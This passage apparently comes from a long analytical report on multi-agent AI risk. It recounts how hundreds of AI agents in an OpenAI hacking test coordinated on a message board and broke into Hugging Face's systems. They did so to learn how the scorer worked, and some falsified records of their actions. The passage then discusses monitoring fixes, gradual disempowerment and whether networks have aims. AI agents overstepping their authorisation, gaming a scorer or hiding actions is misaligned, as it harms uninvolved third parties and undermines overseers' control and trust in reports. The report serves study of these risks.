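Nobody at OpenAI designed this organisation for the test, so it is a clear case of emergent behaviour. The individual rules were less original, because software engineers commonly use owners, holds and signatures, and the models had presumably learned about them from human writing.

It is also uncertain how much the organisation helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even in a very long run. But during the period studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and some of the coordination may have distracted them from the search.

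### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make its task impossible to finish. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to accept. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent had earlier written: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It apparently decided to go ahead eventually.

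These agents gave up less than it seems. Many already expected to fail, because they had seen their flag in a way that broke the rules and thought the scorer would disqualify them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," wrote one that still had a very large budget. By contrast, the agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high. Still, agents shared a great deal that brought them no benefit, and the investigators did not notice any that deliberately used others' work without contributing.

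Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and could disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

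### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at such tests, which would reveal how the scorer worked. They broke in using previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had left exposed online. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

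Hundreds of agents switched to the attack on 11 July, after one of them had shown that it could work. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 percent joined. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
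|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined without an assignment, because they saw what others had found and expected it to be useful. This fits self-organisation better than obedience to a leader. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One of the attack's main coordinators wrote that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

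### What the agents wrote about the rules

The agents understood what OpenAI had asked them to do. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked smaller samples of transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test, and found none.

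One agent worked out that another had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called the upload malicious and refused to take part. A few others set narrower limits. One continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board for consent to email a researcher, from an account that the agents had no right to use, to request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the login details for Hugging Face vetoed the email as social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

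No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed login details. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents in this position did not look for another way to reach a person, and some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

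### How the attack ended and who noticed

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The cause is unknown. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the runs. They doubt that the budgets ran out, because so many runs ended together and the agents had not discussed any such deadline. There is no evidence that a person killed the runs to stop the attack, and OpenAI says it discovered the attack eight days later.

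The first known human intervention against the attack came on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Activity had already fallen sharply by then because of the unexplained stop. One of the locked-out agents concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
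|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using an improvised board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
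| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its own agents were probably responsible |

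In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is the last step. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack.

The flash crash was over before anyone could understand it, but people had weeks to understand the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp in early July that agents were communicating on a board or why it mattered. Wiener feared that criticism would come too late, but the staff who looked into the June alert found the board in time and did not treat it as a reason to stop the test.

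The rebuild on 6 July also erased the messages that agents had left on the service. Two days later, agents had a new board and were writing on it by a different method. OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents' model while earlier boards existed. Habits from training and each agent's pursuit of a passing score could be enough to explain why the board returned after people had removed it, so its return may not be evidence that a network can have an aim.

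### The investigators' limits and OpenAI's account

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the second visit they had roughly 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, which raised coverage to a little over 90 percent. The three took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

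Several important questions were outside their remit:

- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI had responded

The investigators could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. However, they admit that while editing, they considered that too harsh a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

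The volume of text was a bigger problem than the redactions. The three investigators could not read it all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model may have made the agents seem both less deceptive and better coordinated than they were. The raw messages are stronger evidence of how well the teams worked than the model's summaries are. The transcripts could also mislead, because about 7 percent contained actions that agents had falsified. Every case that the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

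OpenAI's report covers a longer period and describes the training, which outsiders could not examine. The company says it taught its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. During one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The company says training also sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways. This account plausibly explains the behaviour, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

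OpenAI says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their task had no solution. They estimate that this was the primary motive for about 60 percent of the agents, while 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records, though the two motives are hard to tell apart.

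OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own findings make this hard to accept without qualification. Agents had already built boards in May and June, though on a smaller scale. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

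### A major warning or a test that agents gamed

Some observers regard the incident as a major warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own, and argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what this implied. OpenAI's report partly agrees, describing the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and advising other organisations to prepare for similar attacks by criminals.

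Others see the episode mainly as agents trying to game a test, on a larger scale because they could communicate. In late July, before the chains of thought became public, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AI developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. It is an old problem, and a single agent can do it alone. In May, for example, an OpenAI agent that was missing a file for its task used someone else's exposed login details to search for the file on Hugging Face.

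The transcripts published in August contradict the suggestion that the agents did not know what they were doing, but they support the rest of this reading. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they aimed almost all their attempts at deception at the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The unusual test conditions also mattered. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's products.

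But a modest motive is not very reassuring when it led to an attack on a company that had nothing to do with the test. Owners will give agents targets in most ordinary jobs, and some of those targets will be impossible. Communication also seems to have done more than increase the amount of cheating. It gave each agent access to what hundreds of others had found, and at least one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

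An experiment could measure this second effect by giving the same agents the same impossible tasks with and without a board. Nobody has published one for the model that led the attack, so it is hard to say how many of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. For the longer term, according to its report of 26 August, the company is isolating high-risk tests more strictly, with fewer shared services and less internet access. It also plans to train agents to resist messages from unverified channels.

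The change most relevant to human oversight is wider monitoring of the agents' chains of thought. A program scans them for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to break out, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding any. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI claims that this system would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach. The claim is believable because these agents wrote down their plans quite openly, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. The system would be less useful against agents that did not put their plans into words.

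Staff found the board on 27 June and let the test continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Under a new rule for such decisions, OpenAI expects staff who are paged by an alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule still relies on a person answering the page. In late August, the company was still building software to stop a test if nobody answered.

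## A scenario of an economy run by machines

OpenAI could switch off its agents in July 2026 because nobody's food, wages or electricity depended on them. Several researchers argue that people could gradually lose the ability to switch off the machines that run a whole economy, even if no machine seeks power. Each firm that hands a decision to software gains an advantage over firms that leave it to people, and after enough firms do this, people may be unable to reverse it. This projection is based on incentives and some history, and nobody has seen it happen.

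### How the production web forms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the best-known version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post of March 2021. He calls the network of firms in his story the "production web". It forms in stages:

1. Software companies sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
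2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that automate less fall behind.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they begin to trade mostly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic manufacturers, can soon operate without anything from outside the group.
4. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
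5. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and the goods are plentiful and cheap.
7. People eventually agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they rely on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out, which machines can do without.

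The early steps require only incentives that firms already have, and the result looks much like Arthur's second economy. The last step requires much more, because the firms must keep expanding after their owners stop wanting what they produce. Critch says that each firm's objective is loosely to maximise production, but that the real objective lies in software trained on what was profitable in the early years. The software is therefore already somewhat misaligned, meaning that it does not fully do what the people it serves want.

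Owners could also lose control of software that obeys them. Suppose a board reviews its automated chief executive's plans every week. A rival drops such reviews and closes deals in hours, so the board tells its own software to report monthly, and later only in emergencies, and the software complies each time. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the weekly review, but competitors can't easily agree to this, and competition law might forbid it.

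Critch also varies the details of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks also automate, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but officials find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

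Critch concludes that the outcome depends on competitive pressure and hardly at all on which firm takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. It matters little who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting one company or one AI system might therefore change nothing. The comparison is useful, but the different versions of the scenario are weak evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch wrote the same ending for each.

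### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains more generally how people could lose control. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because these institutions cannot work without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

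In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of output for over a century. Most people can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work, and growers and cafés produce it because those people want it. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply than people, wages would shrink, and most people would lose influence over what firms produce.

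States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and administer the law. Soldiers and police might refuse an order, and officials apply the law with some judgment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people.

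*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, takes the comparison further. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where most citizens are fairly well off but cannot vote out their rulers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose their political voice than that they would go hungry. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. That supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens' work.

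Culture has depended on people to hold its ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If machines write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread with fewer human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, though the harm was small.

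Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution can weaken itself by correcting a failing one. For example, if wages collapse, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The payments would keep people fed, but the government would then have economic leverage over citizens who had lost their own leverage over it. Companies that profit from automation could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win laws and public attitudes that favour more automation.

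This argument probably overstates how much being useful has protected people. Slaveholders depended entirely on the labour of people whose interests they ignored. Workers gained rights when they could also organise, vote and go to court. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so these other protections would also lose some force.

### How fast a small sector could grow

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The following model is not a forecast but uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how relative disempowerment could happen.

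Suppose machine-run firms produce 1 percent of output today and the rest of the economy grows 3 percent a year. If the machine-run sector grows at a rate *g*, the two are equal after *t* years, where

t = ln 99 / ln[(1 + g) / 1.03]

At 10 percent growth this takes about 70 years, and at 30 percent about 20 years.

| Year | Machine-run share at 10% growth | Machine-run share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
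| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 30 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 70 | 50% | Over 99% |

In the faster case, the sector still produces less than a tenth of output after ten years, and a government might reasonably regard it as a minor concern. After twenty years, it produces more than half. Nobody has become poorer by then, and the rest of the economy is 80 percent larger than at the start, so ordinary figures for income and growth could look excellent throughout.

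The model leaves out nearly everything that people disagree about. It ignores ownership, and the growth of machine-run firms would be good news if the public owned them. It also ignores law, although a government could tax the sector, license it or cap its use of land and electricity. It assumes that somebody buys whatever the machines produce. Constant growth of 30 percent is an extreme assumption, since the whole economy would be growing by about 17 percent a year by year 20. Half of output is also not a threshold for control, because people could be in serious trouble after losing control of a power grid that accounts for 2 percent of output, or could keep control of a machine-run sector that accounts for 90 percent.

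### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from 2025, argues that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. Competition does not obviously change this, because an owner can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the money. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The critic expects a small number of people to end up with most of the wealth. He takes this danger seriously but considers it different from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which everyone loses control.

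This is a good objection to any version in which machines end up with the money. It is less convincing about power, because owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of a king who has practically no say in how the government spends it. Neither example fits perfectly, because the aristocrats lost to other people, and English kings gave up their powers after a civil war and a revolution, so their loss of power did not go unnoticed.

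The law might also let machines own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a legal form called an A-corp and grants that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, so that AIs might control much of the economy. It answers that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably would, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep respecting its citizens' wishes if it no longer needed them as taxpayers or soldiers, and the right to vote doesn't guarantee that it would.

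### Whether loyal AI systems would help

People might also have truthful AI advisers. The 2025 critique points out that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If engineers have learned to make AI systems reliable, these leaders could ask their advisers whether they will lose power on their current course, and they would have good reason to listen. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a breach later, which makes agreements easier to keep.

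But good advice does not remove the pressure to compete. An honest adviser could tell a board that all firms would be better off if they slowed down, but that this firm would lose money if it slowed down alone. The board might understand the danger and still speed up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard it would be to reach a binding agreement. A few AI companies under one government could probably manage it, but it would be much harder for thousands of firms in dozens of countries, each deciding how much of its own purchasing to automate.

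People may not choose truthful advisers anyway. In the version of the scenario that the critic finds most convincing, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply those. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI system is not harmful in itself but becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to value judgments that are not really hers. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with machines alone. Early losses would then look like ordinary defeats by better-equipped rivals, which might delay alarm.

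Estimates of the overall risk differ widely. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI systems are reliable is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He did not assume that the AI would be reliable, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both are personal judgments, and the critic calls his notes very rough.

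### Regulation and human demand

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops, but all of them make matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that this can slow or reverse a technology, or cause a sudden break. He expects some of the largest disruptions to come from the mere anticipation of powerful AI.

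There is already some evidence for resistance. Several large US banks restricted outside payment agents within weeks of the launch of Meta's assistant. Those banks also had deposits to protect, so their example suggests opposition will be strongest where automation threatens an established business. Opposition can also fail, as in Critch's version with the automated banks, where people object too late and in countries that fear losing business to their neighbours.

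Kulveit and colleagues favour regulation but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI-generated revenue. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may lose economic power to one that doesn't. The 2025 critique is more hopeful. It argues that the danger would grow slowly, so people would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help them respond. This is a fair point about the early stages, but it assumes that people would act before reversing course became too difficult.

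The last objection is that production needs customers. As long as people own the wealth, firms have to make what people want, including books, films and other culture. Kulveit and colleagues answer that markets might increasingly serve the operation of AI systems instead of people, for example by building vast computing infrastructure. Owners who spend their profits on themselves might also fall behind those who reinvest.

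This handicap looks modest in a simple example. If machine-run firms earn 30 percent a year, a business whose owner reinvests all the profit grows by 30 percent a year, and one whose owner spends a tenth of it grows by 27 percent. After 20 years, the second business is still about 63 percent as large as the first. Owners could live very well for decades without being driven out, though the gap would keep widening. The objection is no comfort to people who own nothing, because demand counts only if someone can pay.

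### How far firms let agents run alone

Most firms are still a long way from handing over their management. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6 percent of companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes on their own, and another 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). Quinn's *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI* describes a 2026 survey of more than 900 leaders responsible for such projects. Only 13 percent reported using fully autonomous agents, although one would expect this group to be ahead of other firms. Companies that sell automation or monitoring software paid for both surveys, and the questions differed, so the rise from 6 to 13 percent does not establish a trend.

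Other figures suggest reluctance can fade quickly. According to PYMNTS (2026), 98.3 percent of product chiefs at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3 percent refused in November. A drop this large in three months may partly reflect who answered or how they understood the question. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Three quarters thought people working with agents create more value than agents alone. If they are right, competition would favour keeping people involved, at least for now.

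Records of what people do are more informative than their stated plans. According to The Decoder's summary of an Anthropic study, new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Some of the difference may arise because users who trust the agent are more likely to keep using it. Still, people seem to hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent, without pressure from a rival. Even when users do approve actions, they may not check them carefully, as the experiments with lending professionals suggest.

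### When a network becomes too costly to switch off

A network of agents is easy to switch off while people can still do its work. Suppose a supermarket chain lets agents order its food. In the first year, its buyers still know the suppliers and could go back to telephoning them. Then the chain dismisses the buyers, the suppliers close their telephone desks, and the haulage companies start planning their routes from the agents' orders. Each of these decisions saves money. The chain can still switch the agents off, but doing so would now empty the shelves. It also cannot easily leave the network by itself, because the suppliers no longer take orders by telephone.

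*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that speed increases the dependence, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. Essential services could eventually become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk a collapse, much as shutting down a power grid would cause immense harm.

Whether people can stop a system depends partly on who else would suffer, and real systems already differ in this respect. When Moltbook went offline, little outside the site depended on it. In 1985, by contrast, the New York Fed disrupted transfers among other firms just by briefly refusing securities for one bank whose software had broken down.

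People can depend on a system without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A country that cannot do without its power grid can still replace the company that runs it. The ability to change an essential network piece by piece may therefore be more useful than an off switch that people would be afraid to use.

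*Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (Helbing, 2015) recommends dividing complex systems in general into modules with few connections between them, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. It also recommends spare capacity and a variety of components, because some will probably keep working when others fail. For the supermarket chain, this could mean separate ordering systems for each region, agents from more than one supplier, and some staff who can still buy food without the agents. People could then stop one part of the system while the others kept the shelves full.

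Helbing's advice to decentralise control is harder to apply here. He values self-organising systems because they recover from moderate disturbances without central direction. But a deliberate attempt to stop a network is also a disturbance, and the network might recover from that too. Designers would need to make the network robust against accidents while leaving people a way to shut off each module, and these aims partly conflict.

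Staff also need to practise the fallback. Those who have not placed an order by hand for five years will not manage it in an emergency, so the chain would occasionally have to run for a day without its agents to find out what fails. It would be paying for people and stock it rarely used, while its rivals saved that money. A regulator could remove this disadvantage among domestic chains by requiring the same drills of all of them, but firms that compete with foreign ones would still face it.

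## Whether a network can have aims of its own

The supermarket chain's ordering agents could become very hard to switch off even if none of them were trying to stay on. People might still say that the network "wants" to keep running, much as they say that water wants to run downhill. For the claim to be more than a figure of speech, it has to imply something further, such as that the network would respond if someone found a new way to switch it off.

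### The global brain

The idea that a network could have a mind is older than the web. In his 1980s book *The Global Brain*, the British writer Peter Russell argued that evolution tends to reach a new level of organisation once a system has about ten billion closely linked units. A simple bacterium contains roughly that many atoms, and the human cortex roughly that many nerve cells. The human population would soon be almost ten billion, and telecommunications were linking people together.

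In the mid-1990s, some complexity researchers extended the idea to computers. They expected a sudden transition once the internet had enough users, connections and traffic, and thought the network might then learn, adapt and solve problems that no individual could. Synchronised bursts of online activity might be a sign of this transition, because groups of nerve cells fire together when a brain perceives something.

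The figure of ten billion depends on what one counts, since the bacterium's total leaves out about 40 billion water molecules. Synchrony is also a poor sign that a network has aims of its own. Nerve cells fire in synchrony during an epileptic seizure, and internet traffic jumps when a popular football match begins.

A more basic objection is that a network can have many connections without having a goal. The telephone network linked much of the world for decades and, as far as anyone could tell, had no aims. Comparing networks with brains obscures this point, because a brain belongs to an animal that evolution has given hunger, fear and other reasons to act. A network could process information very well without having any such reasons.

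### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

The global-brain writers mostly predicted new capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats capabilities and goals as separate parts of emergent agency. A termite colony can build a mound but a single termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent capability. It is also an emergent goal, because supposing that the colony has this goal predicts its behaviour well, though it would be unreasonable to attribute the goal to a single termite. A group can also have a goal that it is bad at achieving.

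One example of a dangerous emergent capability is a chain of narrow AI systems in which one plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone, though presumably someone would still have to set that goal.

An emergent goal would not need such a person. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is meant to raise engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together they could shift users' political views. That shift could be a side effect, like a traffic jam. It would look much more like a goal if the bots changed their methods whenever users' views drifted back.

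Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents which rely on one another might come to protect the group's existence, because each needs the others to finish its task. They call all of this quite speculative. In 2025 they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of no collective agency of any kind that posed an obvious risk. They did know of a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control.

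### Whether the goal helps to predict anything

Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett when they credit the colony with a goal. In his view, which he called the intentional stance, it makes sense to ascribe a goal to something when this helps to predict what it will do. Someone playing against Samuel's checkers program would do well to assume it was trying to win, because tracing its calculations by hand would take far too long. By contrast, supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not help anyone predict its fall.

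It is usually simpler to explain a network's behavior by the separate goals of its members. Attributing a goal to the network itself is justified only if it helps an observer predict something those separate goals don't explain, or predict the same things with much less work. But how much work it saves depends on the observer. A regulator who sees only prices may find "these two firms are trying to keep prices high" the best description available, while an engineer with both programs' code may not need it. By this standard, a network could lose its aim when somebody obtained the code, which would be odd.

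Another problem is that a goal can fit behaviour by accident. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, "it aims to block the pipe" describes the outcome very well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against a related definition, which counts something as an agent if ascribing a goal to it shortens the description of its behaviour.

### A group judgment that most members reject

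The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit instead require that a group form and act on attitudes of its own, which are not simply its members' attitudes taken one by one. Majority voting shows how a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members.

Suppose three AI agents handle mortgages for a bank, which lends only if the applicant's income is secure and the house is worth enough:

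| Agent | Is the income secure? | Is the house worth enough? | Should the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three agents think the income is secure, and two think the house is worth enough. The bank's rule is to lend when both conditions are met, but two agents would refuse the loan because each thinks a different condition is not met. If the system takes a vote on each condition and applies the rule to the results, it approves a loan that most of its members oppose. Someone who knew only each agent's opinion of the loan would wrongly predict a refusal.

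The votes on the two conditions and the rule together determine the result. But a group that has to give consistent reasons cannot always follow its majority on every point, so it will sometimes hold a judgment that most of its members reject.

The example also shows that a very simple machine can meet the condition. A dozen lines of code could run this vote, using the rule the bank chose. A judgment about one loan is also not an aim unless the group keeps acting on it when circumstances change.

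### What the group would do if its actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues test for this kind of change. They define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes because it would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

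Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. With probability *p* the mouse ends up on the side it heads for, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If it heads left, its chance is 1 minus this number. An experimenter can change *p* or *q* and watch what the mouse does:

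| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |

In the last row the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so a mouse that wants the cheese should head away from it. A mouse that merely runs towards the smell would go right. The experimenter has to let the mouse learn about each change through repeated trials, since even a clever mouse cannot adapt to a change it cannot notice.

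The method can also distinguish what an agent wants from the means it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. The equivalent test for a network would be to make some outcome useless to its members and see whether the network still pursued it.

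A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most AI models that learn by trial and error, because such a model usually stops adapting when its training ends.

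The method has weaknesses that matter for groups. It treats agents with the same goal as a single agent, a mistake that Kenton and colleagues demonstrate with a person and the robot that assists her. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Similarly, a network's apparent aim could be a means to something that the researcher did not measure.

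### Three routes to a group aim

The simplest way for a network to acquire an aim is for its members to share one. If a company gives a thousand copies of a model the same target, the group may keep pursuing it when some copies fail, but anyone who had read the instructions could have predicted this. A shared aim is more interesting if the members arrived at it themselves.

Selection could produce something like an aim without any member having it. Hammond and colleagues warn that the way people train, choose and use AI agents can favour undesirable behaviour. The same could happen to whole networks. Suppose that firms run 100 ordering networks, of which 95 are easy to switch off and 5 are so entangled with suppliers that switching them off is expensive. Each year firms retire 10 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the entangled ones:

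| Year | Easy to switch off | Entangled | Entangled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 40 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 61% |

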